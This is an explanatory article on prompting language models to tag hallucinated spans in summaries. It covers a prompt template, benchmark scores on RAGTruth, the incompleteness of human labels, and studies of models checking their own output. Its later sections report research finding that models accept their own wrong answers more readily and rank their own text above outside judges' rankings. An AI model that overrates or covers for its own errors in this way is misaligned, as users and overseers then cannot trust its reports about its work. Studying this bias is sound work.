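Asking a model to classify each error as well as mark it makes the task harder. Kasner and colleagues had models check short texts about weather, phones and football matches against the underlying data, using six categories such as "contradictory", "not checkable" and "misleading". OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.46 when any overlap with the human annotations counted, but 0.33 when the category also had to match. On a separate task with 18 categories of propaganda technique, its F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The researchers reviewed 108 of the models' annotations on the data task by hand, and 13 marked a real problem but gave it the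 wrong category.

A single "unsupported" tag is therefore the safer default. Splitting it in two may be worthwhile if the types lead to different actions. An editor can often use the source to correct a statement it contradicts, but has to cut a statement it never mentions or find another source for it. A tester who uses types should also score the tags while ignoring type, to see whether the model is missing errors or only giving them the wrong type.

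Missing information should not be one of the types, because an omission leaves no words to tag. Grammar determines where a missing word belongs in a sentence, but a missing fact could go almost anywhere. Every summary also omits most of its source, and whether an omission is a fault depends on what the reader needs. Kasner and colleagues therefore recommend combining span annotation with another method for omissions. A separate request could have the model quote important passages of the source that the summary leaves out. If an omission makes a remaining statement misleading, however, the model can tag that statement.

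### A prompt template

This template uses a quoted list, which works with any model that returns text:

```
Below are a source and a summary of it, with numbered sentences.

Find every part of the summary that the source contradicts or
does not support.
- Judge by the source alone. Mark unsupported details even if
  you believe they are true.
- Do not mark paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from
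  the source.
- Do not mark omissions.

The model should return only a JSON object with the key "spans", which holds a list with one entry per unsupported part. Each entry should first give the number of the summary sentence in "sentence", then one short sentence comparing it with the source in "reason", and finally the shortest unsupported part in "quote". The quote should be copied exactly from the summary, including any mistakes. If the same words occur elsewhere in that sentence, the model should add neighbouring words until the quote is unique.

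If there is nothing to mark, return {"spans": []}.

SOURCE:
[text]

SUMMARY:
1. [first sentence]
2. [second sentence]
```

The first rule sets the strict standard for true additions. The next two keep the model from marking acceptable rewording or trying to tag missing information. Detailed rules like these improved the tags in Kasner and colleagues' tests. Worked examples helped one model and hurt another, so the template has none.

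The sentence number distinguishes phrases that recur in different sentences, and asking for a unique quote handles repeats within one sentence. In the council summary, the model should quote "4 million pounds for the library". The words "mistakes included" discourage the model from silently correcting errors when it quotes, but cannot prevent it. The reason comes before the quote, as in Kasner and colleagues' format, so that it can influence what the model quotes. An empty list lets the model report explicitly that a summary has no hallucinations.

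Many providers can force the output to be valid JSON. Semin and colleagues found that this sometimes lowered scores, because models without the restriction occasionally wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning models don't have this problem because they keep their reasoning separate from the answer.

The program that reads the output should search the numbered sentence for each quote and accept the quote only if it occurs exactly once. It should send any other quote back to the model or to a person. It also has to treat an unreadable or unfinished answer as a failed check, because counting it as an empty list would pass the summary as faithful.

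## How accurate the tags are, and how far the human labels can be trusted

Even when a program can locate every quote, the accuracy of the tags depends on which spans the model chooses. Researchers have mostly measured this accuracy on the news summaries in RAGTruth. General-purpose models from 2025 tag up to about two thirds of the text that RAGTruth's annotators labelled as unsupported, but usually more than half of what they tag has no label. Missing labels explain part of this excess. When people rechecked some of the responses, they found far more hallucinations than the original annotators had.

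### What RAGTruth contains

Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 responses. The models summarised 943 news articles, answered 989 questions from retrieved passages and described 1,033 businesses from structured data. Two annotators, with degrees in English, communications or a related field, independently marked the unsupported spans in each response. If their labels differed considerably, there was a third review. Each span also has one of four types, illustrated here with invented sentences about the council news item:

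| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The council approved 5 million pounds, when the source gives 4 million |
| Subtle conflict | The council shelved the library vote, when it only postponed it |
| Evident baseless information | The library employs 12 people, a figure that is not in the source |
| Subtle baseless information | Councillors were reluctant to decide on the library, which is only a guess |

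The average number of labelled hallucinations per summary rose with article length, from 0.29 for the shortest third of the articles to 0.44 for the longest third. Hallucinations were also more common towards the end of a summary.

Most later researchers score their taggers on the same test set, which has 900 summaries of 150 articles. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, found that only 2.9% of the characters in the set are labelled. The average summary has about 690 characters, about 20 of them labelled, although most summaries have no labels. A model that tagged every character would have a precision of 0.029 and an F1 of 0.056, which is the baseline for the scores below.

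### Scores of general-purpose models

Dong and colleagues list scores on these summaries for several models not specially trained for the task. The table adds GPT-4-turbo, which Niu and colleagues tested on the same summaries. The last two columns are estimates that combine the published scores with Yamada and Arase's count.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Characters tagged per summary | Labelled characters among them |
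|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.147 | 0.654 | 0.241 | 89 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.434 | 0.344 | 0.384 | 16 | 7 |
| o3 | 0.407 | 0.601 | 0.485 | 30 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.330 | 0.655 | 0.439 | 40 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.249 | 0.684 | 0.365 | 55 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 0.440 | 0.504 | 0.470 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.457 | 0.511 | 0.482 | 22 | 10 |

Oddly, GPT-5 has a lower F1 than both its own smaller version and Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-5 has the highest recall in the table, but it tags nearly twice as much text as o3. Per summary, it tags about two more labelled characters than o3 and about 24 more unlabelled ones.

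GPT-5 may be too quick to tag correct text as hallucinated, but it may also be finding real errors that the annotators missed, or marking a whole clause where they marked one word. These scores can't distinguish between the three explanations, and the prompt makes all of them plausible. Dong and colleagues' printed prompt for summaries tells the model to decide whether the summary contains hallucinations, reason in steps and list the spans. It doesn't define a hallucination or specify how long a span should be, so the model isn't given the criteria that RAGTruth's annotators used. Models trained on RAGTruth's labels can learn those criteria, which may be part of the reason they reach an F1 of up to 0.58 on the summaries.

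All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models may well do better, but GPT-5's result suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily score higher on these labels.

### What low precision means for a reader

A person who checks only the text that GPT-5 tags has to look at about 8% of the average summary, and that 8% contains 68% of the labelled text. This saves a lot of work for someone who would otherwise compare the whole summary with its source, even though three quarters of the tagged characters have no label. Low precision is much more harmful if a program deletes whatever the model tags. On average, the program would remove about 41 unlabelled characters from each summary along with 14 labelled ones.

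Whole false alarms and overly long tags both lower precision, so a precision of 0.25 doesn't mean that three out of four tags are false alarms. If a model tagged all 17 words of the council summary that ends "voted to close the library", its precision would be only 5/17, or 0.29, but the tagged sentence would still contain a real error.

Long tags cannot be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-4-turbo. Niu and colleagues also tested whether it could tell which summaries contained any hallucination. It flagged 97.6% of the summaries in which annotators had marked a hallucination, but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged had one marked. Dong and colleagues do not report these figures for GPT-5.

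GPT-5 left about a third of the labelled text untagged and o3 left 40%, so a lack of tags is weak evidence that a summary is faithful.

### GPT-4 on patient summaries

The scores were lower still in an older and harder test. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 tagged summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language. The source was the "brief hospital course" section of the doctors' notes. Two sixth-year medical students had labelled the unsupported spans, taking 12 to 18 minutes per summary.

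On 100 summaries written by language models, GPT-4's best F1 was 0.162, with a precision of 0.130 and a recall of 0.215. On 100 summaries written by doctors, its best F1 was 0.204. A simpler program, which marked every medical term in the summary that was not in the source, scored 0.058 on the model-written summaries and 0.102 on the doctors'. The scoring gives partial credit for a tag that overlaps a labelled span without matching it exactly, so these figures are not directly comparable with the character-based scores on RAGTruth.

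GPT-4 wrote 60 of the 100 summaries it tagged, using three different prompts, and two trained versions of Llama 2 wrote the other 40. There were five summaries for each of 20 patients. The researchers did not report separate scores for GPT-4's own summaries, which contained only 31 of the 114 hallucinations. The overall recall of 0.215 amounts to credit for about 24.5 hallucinations. Depending on how many of those were in GPT-4's summaries, its recall on its own hallucinations could be anywhere from 0 to 79%.

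The researchers' prompt could also ask GPT-4 to list and explain the errors before it tagged the summary, but their results do not show whether this helped. In one row, marked as having no chain of thought, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.099 on the generated summaries. GPT-4 also had to choose the right one of 11 error types in that row, and there is no row for the same task with a chain of thought.

### Hallucinations that the annotators missed

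All these scores rest on the assumption that the human labels are correct and complete, but RAGTruth's are clearly incomplete. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, a relabelled set that the company Blue Guardrails published in 2025. Two annotators independently reviewed each of 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set, and the number of labelled spans rose from 86 to 865.

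This tenfold increase may not apply to the rest of the collection. The 408 responses originally had about 0.21 labelled spans each, half the average for answers and summaries in RAGTruth as a whole, so the original annotators may have missed more errors than usual in them. The new annotators may also have been stricter. Even so, many of the tags counted as false alarms in earlier tests were probably correct.

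An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model tags 100 words in a batch of summaries, and 25 of them are among the 37 words that annotators labelled. Its F1 is 0.36, about the same as GPT-5's on RAGTruth. A second team then finds 60 more unsupported words. The model's new score depends on how many of those 60 it had already tagged:

| Labels | Tagged words with a label | All labelled words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
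|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 37 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| New, if the model had tagged 40 of the 60 | 65 | 97 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| New, if the model had tagged none of the 60 | 25 | 97 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The model's tags are the same in all three rows, so precision can only stay the same or rise when annotators add labels, but recall can fall sharply.

LettuceDetect is a small detector trained on RAGTruth's original labels. On those labels, its precision is between 0.53 and 0.67, depending on the version of the detector and on whether it checks answers or summaries. When Yu and colleagues scored it on RAGTruth++, which has more labels, its precision was 0.912 and its recall only 0.135. Some of the rise in precision is automatic, because even a random tag is more likely to match a label when there are more of them. But at a precision of 0.912, fewer than one in ten of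 its tags were false alarms, so the detector seems to be usually right when it tags something but to miss most hallucinations.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini but not GPT-5 or o3, so it is unclear which row of the invented example is closer to the truth for those two models. When they asked GPT-4o mini directly for the hallucinated spans in the 408 responses, its spans barely matched the labelled ones, with a span F1 of 0.081. It was much better at telling whether a response contained a hallucination, with a precision of 0.861 and a recall of 0.630.

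The same model did far better when it worked through a response claim by claim. In Yu and colleagues' procedure:

1. The model splits each sentence of the response into single claims, without seeing the source.
2. It compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, each 25 sentences long.
3. It checks the claim again against the whole source, in case the evidence is spread over several chunks.
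4. A program traces each unsupported claim back to the text it came from.

This raised GPT-4o mini's span F1 from 0.081 to 0.404 and cost about one US cent per response. The researchers attribute most of the gain to checking separate claims against small parts of the source.

### A wider relabelling, and a newer model

Yu and colleagues also relabelled 2,675 responses, nearly all of RAGTruth's test set, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model's judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 responses, which two of the researchers then reviewed by hand. They found at least one hallucination in 676 responses where none had been labelled, and the number of labelled spans roughly tripled.

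If the model agreed with the original annotators that a response was clean, the researchers left the labels unchanged, so any hallucination that both missed is still unlabelled. They checked 70 of the cases where the two agreed and found more than 98% correct, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. The procedure may also favour checkers that are themselves language models, because they are likely to notice the same errors as the model that chose the cases for review.

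The newest general-purpose model in any of these tests is GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model from the end of 2025. Yu and colleagues used it in place of GPT-4o mini in their claim-by-claim procedure, but report only how well it judged whole responses. Its F1 was higher than GPT-4o mini's on RAGTruth++ (0.887 versus 0.776) but lower on RAGTruth-Enhance (0.795 versus 0.845).

GLM-4.7's recall on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.992, but its precision was 0.663. The researchers' figures imply that about 60% of the responses contain a labelled hallucination, so GLM-4.7 must have flagged around nine in ten. Flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.75. As with GPT-5, the extra flags could be false alarms or errors that people still have not labelled. Either way, a check that flags nearly everything does little to help a reader decide which responses to look at.

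### How often annotators agree

If two careful people mark different spans in the same summary, no model can match both. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, the two medical students labeled the summaries separately and then discussed their labels. They settled on an average of 1.14 hallucinations per generated summary, of which both students had found an average of 0.67 (59%) before the discussion. For the doctors' summaries, the share was 54%.

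The published figures can also be used to score each student as a tagger against the final labels. When whole hallucinations are counted instead of characters, one student had a precision of 65% and a recall of 70%, and the other had 86% and 89%. Even these scores are generous, because the students decided the final labels themselves.

The students' agreement was lower when measured by how far their spans overlapped, with an F1 of 0.44 on the generated summaries, or 0.27 when the error type also had to match. GPT-4's F1 of 0.16 looks less poor next to the students' 0.44 than next to a perfect score, but it was still well below the human level. The GPT-4 and student figures do not come from exactly the same formula.

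RAGTruth's annotators agreed more often. Niu and colleagues report a consistency of 91.8% on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% on the spans, but they don't explain how they calculated either figure. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are complete, because annotators who overlook the same error still count as agreeing. The relabelled sets suggest that this happened often.

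More annotators do not necessarily make the labels reliable. For *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026), six students checked 1,938 sentences from news summaries by three models, including GPT-4o. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a sentence was faithful was 0.39 when the students worked alone, and 0.51 on a separate set of summaries where they could revise their labels after seeing everyone else's.

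At least one student objected to about 430 of the sentences. Only one student objected to 149 of these, over a third, and the researchers left those sentences without a final label. Most other datasets have only one or two annotators per text, so whether such a sentence was labelled would have depended on who read it. Tanaka and colleagues chose articles where GPT-4o had flagged a possible error in at least one summary, so disagreement may be less common in ordinary summaries.

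Some disagreements were about plain errors. One article describes a story that was trending on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, but the summary has it trending on WeChat, a different service. Two of the six students marked the sentence as faithful, two thought it was a bad paraphrase, and two thought the model had added information. A reader who doesn't know the two services could easily take one name for a version of the other.

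### Which errors people and models miss

The original RAGTruth labels are mostly for blatant errors. By Yamada and Arase's count, the two subtle types make up less than 8% of the labelled characters in the test summaries. The errors that Yu and colleagues added to RAGTruth-Enhance are rather different:

| Kind of error | Share of the 3,540 new spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The easiest place to enter a country becomes a "common route" into it |
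| Wrong number or logic | 25% | 95 passengers and 5 crew become "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | Damages that someone would have to prove become damages that they cannot prove |
| Outside knowledge | 8% | A plaintiff called "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10% | |

More than half of the errors that people had missed were generalisations or inferences, where the summary goes a little further than its source. Labelling these is partly a matter of judgment, so a second team with stricter standards would find more. But a quarter of the new spans were wrong numbers, such as "100 passengers and 5 crew", which are clearly errors. The original annotators presumably overlooked them.

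GPT-4 had similar trouble with vague errors. Hegselmann and colleagues report its recall for each type of error, and this table combines their figures for the doctors' summaries and the generated ones:

| Type of error | Number of labels | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported number | 10 | 65% |
| Fact that the source contradicts | 22 | 43% |
| Unsupported medication | 44 | 36% |
| Unsupported symptom, disease or finding | 79 | 16% |
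| Unsupported wording that fits no other type | 120 | 10% |

The first two rows contain few labels, so their percentages are rough, but they differ greatly from the last row, which covers the most common type of error. GPT-4 was best at finding errors that a reader could check by looking up one detail. Niu and colleagues likewise found that detectors caught more of the evident hallucinations than of the subtle ones.

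Some checkers miss most contradictions. Yamada and Arase's detector, a small trained model, predicts each word of the summary from the source and marks the words it cannot predict with confidence. It caught 50% of the text with evident baseless information but only 17% of the text with evident conflicts, because a sentence with one changed fact still closely resembles the source. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a single direct prompt, it detected a contradiction in only 27.5% of the responses that contained one.

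Common knowledge is a different problem for annotators, who have to decide how much of it a summary can add. Hegselmann and colleagues accepted general medical advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed", even when it was not in the source. If the source mentioned an EEG, a recording of brain activity, a summary could add that neurology had evaluated it, since neurologists normally do. But it could not name the "Neuro Epilepsy Service", because specific departments had to appear in the source.

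The students worked out this distinction while practising on examples. GPT-4's prompt includes the main rules but not these later clarifications, so some of its apparent mistakes may be due to the missing rules. RAGTruth's annotators labelled even true additions, so a tag that is correct in one dataset could be a false alarm in the other.

Changes in certainty are especially easy to miss. Yu and colleagues report that their procedure sometimes treats a cautious statement in the source and a firmer one in the summary as equivalent, and the original annotators also missed some inferences stated as fact. An error that both the annotators and the model miss doesn't lower the model's score. In legal or medical summaries, where "may" and "will" can lead to different decisions, a person should compare such words with the source even if the model has tagged nothing.

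## Checking its own summary compared with checking another model's

Most published tagging scores come from models checking other models' text, so they don't show whether a model tags a summary less accurately because it wrote it. A limited search found no study that scores source-based tags separately for a model's own summaries and for other models' summaries. Hegselmann and colleagues had GPT-4 tag some of its own summaries but did not score those separately.

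The evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering questions about medical images, solving maths problems and choosing the better of two texts. It suggests that models miss more of their own mistakes than of another model's, probably in large part because they repeat the misreading that caused the mistakes. The size of this effect for summaries is unknown.

### Why authorship might matter

Suppose a model misread the sentence about the postponed vote and wrote that the council had voted to close the library. To check the summary, it has to reread that sentence, and it may misread it again.

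A model may also miss errors in its own summary because the wording is familiar. Since a language model picks probable words, it will usually assign its own summary a high probability on a second reading, and it may treat probable text as correct. Or it may recognise its own style and favour the summary for that reason. Finally, the difficulty may come from training data, which contains few examples of self-correction because people rarely publish text in which the writer makes a mistake and corrects it a line later.

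These explanations differ in which remedies should work:

| Possible cause | Would a fresh session help? | Would rewording the summary help? | Would a different model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the source in the same way again | No | No | Yes, unless it makes the same misreading |
| Familiar wording looks right | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model recognises its own text and favours it | Partly, since the style remains | Yes | Yes |
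| Training data seldom show self-correction | Yes | No | Yes |

Every explanation in the table predicts that a different model would do better, so a good result from an outside checker doesn't show which one is right. Familiar wording and recognition are especially hard to tell apart. One way to separate them is to tell the model who wrote the text, which should change the result only if recognition matters.

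### Giving the same text to its author and to outsiders

The obvious test is to compare a model's accuracy on its own summaries with its accuracy on other models' summaries. But the two sets contain different hallucinations, and one set may simply be harder. In this invented example, models A and B summarise the same articles and then each checks all the summaries:

| Checker | Hallucinations caught in A's summaries | Hallucinations caught in B's summaries |
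|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% |
| B, if A's hallucinations are just harder to spot | 50% | 70% |
| B, if authorship matters | 70% | 50% |

A's results are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether A is blind to its own mistakes. We need B's results on the same summaries to tell the cases apart. We also need B's results on its own summaries, because if B caught 70% of A's hallucinations and 90% of its own, it would just be the better checker.

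*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models find errors in solutions to hard maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in the benchmark's Gemini solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because the errors in the Gemini solutions were harder to find, not because Gemini has trouble with its own mistakes, since GPT-5 also did worst on those solutions.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, including its own, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for some checkers being more lenient than others and some models' errors being easier to accept.

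All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of accepting it (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. For example, if another model accepted a wrong answer 60% of the time, the model that wrote it would accept it 78% to 93% of the time. Every check took place in a fresh session with the author's name hidden, so the conversation that produced the answer cannot explain the result.

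Jin and colleagues also had each model answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer. In 79% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one, as expected if the misreading recurs. Familiar wording or a tendency to stick with the earlier answer can't explain this, because the model couldn't see that answer.

A narrower check worked somewhat better. When the two answers disagreed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image and asked it in a new session that included neither answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. Jin and colleagues tried this only on images, but the equivalent for the council summary would be to ask in a new session, without including the summary, whether the source reports a vote on the library or a postponement.

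These effects may not be the same size in summaries. Small models often struggle to read medical scans, while large models seldom have trouble with a plain sentence in a news item. The closest parallel in summarization is probably a source that is easy to misread, such as a long contract or a conversation in which it is unclear who agreed to what.

*PROVE* (2026), another test on medical images, reports a similar pattern. Checking by a different model scored an AUROC of 0.821, and self-checking scored 0.726. AUROC is the chance that a checker rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the difference between the two scores could be due to the choice of checker, because GPT-5.4 did all the cross-model checking and was also the strongest checker. It scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65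 on theirs.

In another result from *PROVE*, four models each checked the answers of all four, and each did worst on its own. This is harder to explain by differences in how difficult the answers were to check, because all four models should then have done worst on the same set.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) comes closer to tagging, because it tries to locate the point in a text where a hallucination begins. The researchers trained small detectors on a model's internal activity as it processed the text. With one type of detector, an outside model's activity was a better guide to where the hallucination began than the activity of the model that wrote the text. With two simpler types, the writing model's activity was slightly better. The researchers didn't prompt either model for tags, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would tag the text.

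### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports the most widely quoted figure about models and their own mistakes, a "blind spot" of 64.5%. The figure measures something narrower than the effect of a model having written the text itself.

In a chat, hidden markers show the model which text came from the user and which is its own. Tsui put an identical mistake in one place or the other. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the mistake is "The answer is 3." In one condition, that sentence stands at the start of the model's own reply and the model continues from there. In the other, the sentence is part of the user's message and the model writes a new reply. The measure compares how often the model still reaches the right answer:

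blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | mistake in the model's reply) / P(right answer | mistake in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally often in both conditions, and 1 means that it never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. Tsui tested 14 open-source models that do not reason before answering, on three sets of questions. Their average accuracy was:

| Where the mistake stands | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
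|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

For school maths, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average blind spot over all the models and question sets is 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these mistakes, but they tended to continue as if the text so far were right.

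Tsui traces this to training data, with good evidence. In common collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no correcting word such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though few of the examples were about maths. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

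Tsui also shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B towards the pattern that appears when the mistake is in the user's message. The text stayed the same, but the model recovered from 31% of the school maths mistakes, up from 2%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. So the position of a mistake in the conversation can by itself keep the model from correcting it.

The 64.5% figure is a ratio between two accuracies, and almost all the tasks are mathematics or logic puzzles without a source to consult, so it doesn't mean that models overlook 64.5% of the hallucinations in their summaries. Tsui inserted the main mistakes instead of using ones the models had written, and so makes a claim only about the position of the text, not its authorship. Tsui also didn't ask the models to check anything. A prompt that tells a model to tag its summary already asks it to look back, which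 may have some of the effect that "Wait" has here. The leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer, so a result for models that don't is a poor guide to them.

In a smaller experiment that used real mistakes, Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own wrong answers to maths and factual questions, this time in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes. The comparison figure is zero by definition, because Tsui selected mistakes that the models had left uncorrected. Some of the gain could therefore come from having a second try.

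This result is more relevant to self-tagging than the 64.5%, and less encouraging. Moving the mistake to the user's message solved most of the problem when the mistake was somebody else's, but left about nine in ten of the model's own mistakes uncorrected. Some of these models may not have known enough to answer correctly wherever the mistake was placed, which is less of a problem when the source contains the answer. Still, the result fits with Jin and colleagues' finding that models given a second chance mostly repeat themselves.

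### The same session or a fresh one

If the position of the text matters, a model should check a summary more accurately when it arrives in a new message than when it is part of the model's earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found this for code in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). When models rated their own code, AUROC was 0.89 in the same response, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.99 in a new context. Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

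Song's experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed texts with planted errors, gives weaker support for a fresh session. The full results cover four conditions, with three runs of each:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the text and the original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
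| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session found slightly fewer of the planted errors than a single review in the original session but raised fewer false alarms, so neither is clearly better. Results also varied a lot between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in the first but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage because its significance test used only the first run, and the second version withdrew that claim.

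The second review in the original session did clearly worse than the review in a fresh session (p = 0.004). It produced about as many findings as the first review, but fewer of them were right. Someone who wants a second check should therefore start a new session instead of asking "are you sure?" in the old one.

Even this comparison is flawed, because Claude reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, while the answer key was in Korean. Reviewing in English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have made its findings harder to match with the key, so the language difference could have favored either session.

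For summaries, a fresh session still seems the better default. It requires little more than sending the source again, it removes a bias that Tsui and Khullar et al. both measured, and it wasn't clearly worse in either experiment on sessions. But it probably won't fix a misreading, because the same model will read the same source.

### Whether models favour their own text

A larger body of research examines whether models prefer their own text when they act as judges, a tendency called self-preference. Some of the early work used summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more.

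A model may prefer its own summary because it really is better, so later researchers looked at cases where it was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this is not enough. A judge that is unsure which of two summaries is better will choose its own about half the time, without any bias. They therefore replaced the judge's own losing summary with a losing summary by another model and measured

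difference = P(judge picks its own losing summary) − P(judge picks the other model's losing summary)

where both summaries compete against the same better one.

On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries a 49% chance of being the better one, although the right answer was always the other summary. It gave the stand-ins an even higher chance, by about 18 percentage points. On a second collection of news articles, it favored the stand-ins by 23 points, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on both collections. For these summaries, the apparent self-preference was entirely due to poor judgment.

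The control is imperfect because GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and because a stand-in may have lost more narrowly than the judge's own summary, in which case the judge would be right to rate the stand-in higher. Some self-preference also remained. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, but about half of the individual tests still showed a statistically significant bias. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

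Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used much newer models and kept the text fixed. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author

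If the outsiders place an answer fourth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +1. The average bias was +1.22 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Answer quality cannot explain this, because the author and the outsiders ranked the same text.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, also found self-preference for most pairs after subtracting human preferences and those of six unrelated judges. It therefore seems fairly clear that models often rank their own text too high, though the early studies exaggerated the effect.

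Models seem to prefer their own answers because of wording or style more than deliberate favouritism. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, whereas deliberate favouritism should have increased it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite all the answers in the same lively style. The excess preference of one version of Llama 3.1 8B for its own answers then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes the wording less familiar but also makes the author harder to recognise, so this experiment alone could not show which of these effects reduced the preference.

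These results don't show that a model overlooks errors in text it prefers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Across the eight models, the gap between a model's score for its own answers and the outside judges' score ranged from −0.75 to +0.67. A model can rank its own summary first and still tag every hallucination in it. Ansari and colleagues also had no answer key because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

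Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested something closer to error detection. Their judge models decided whether a text met a single requirement, such as containing no commas, and a program determined the correct answer. For requirements that a text failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own text by its rate for unrelated models' text, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

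On simple instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the ratios were close to 1 and only two differed from it significantly. When the judges had to predict whether a program would pass a test, most ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

GPT-5's ratio probably reflects the kind of faults in its code rather than favouritism. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so most faults left in its code are ones its own reasoning failed to catch, while weaker models' code also contains obvious faults. GPT-5's faults may also occur in harder problems, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference in general remains after they control for difficulty.

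The contrast between the two tasks suggests that who wrote the text matters little when a model only has to look something up, and more when checking requires the same reasoning as writing. If that holds for summaries, a model should be nearly as good at finding a wrong date in its own summary as in another model's, but worse at noticing a wrong conclusion drawn from several passages when the conclusion is its own.

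There is little evidence from tasks with a source document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), models judged whether answers were supported by a long document, and they rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average. The difference is small, and the models judged whole answers rather than spans.

### Detecting false sentences from memory

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned step by step. The task differs from self-tagging in two ways, so the paper does not supply the missing experiment.

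The model saw a single sentence, without a source, and had to judge from memory whether it contained misinformation. In one example, a sentence calls the musician Paul Mounsey Irish when he is Scottish. Spotting that error requires recalling who Mounsey is. Detection rates varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo found more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment.

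GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the false sentences on request, by changing one key word in a true sentence to make it false but plausible, so they were also not hallucinations in the usual sense. The model wrote "Ireland" to meet that request, not because it had Mounsey's nationality wrong. A real hallucination may be harder for the model that wrote it to detect, because the cause of the mistake may still be present when it checks.

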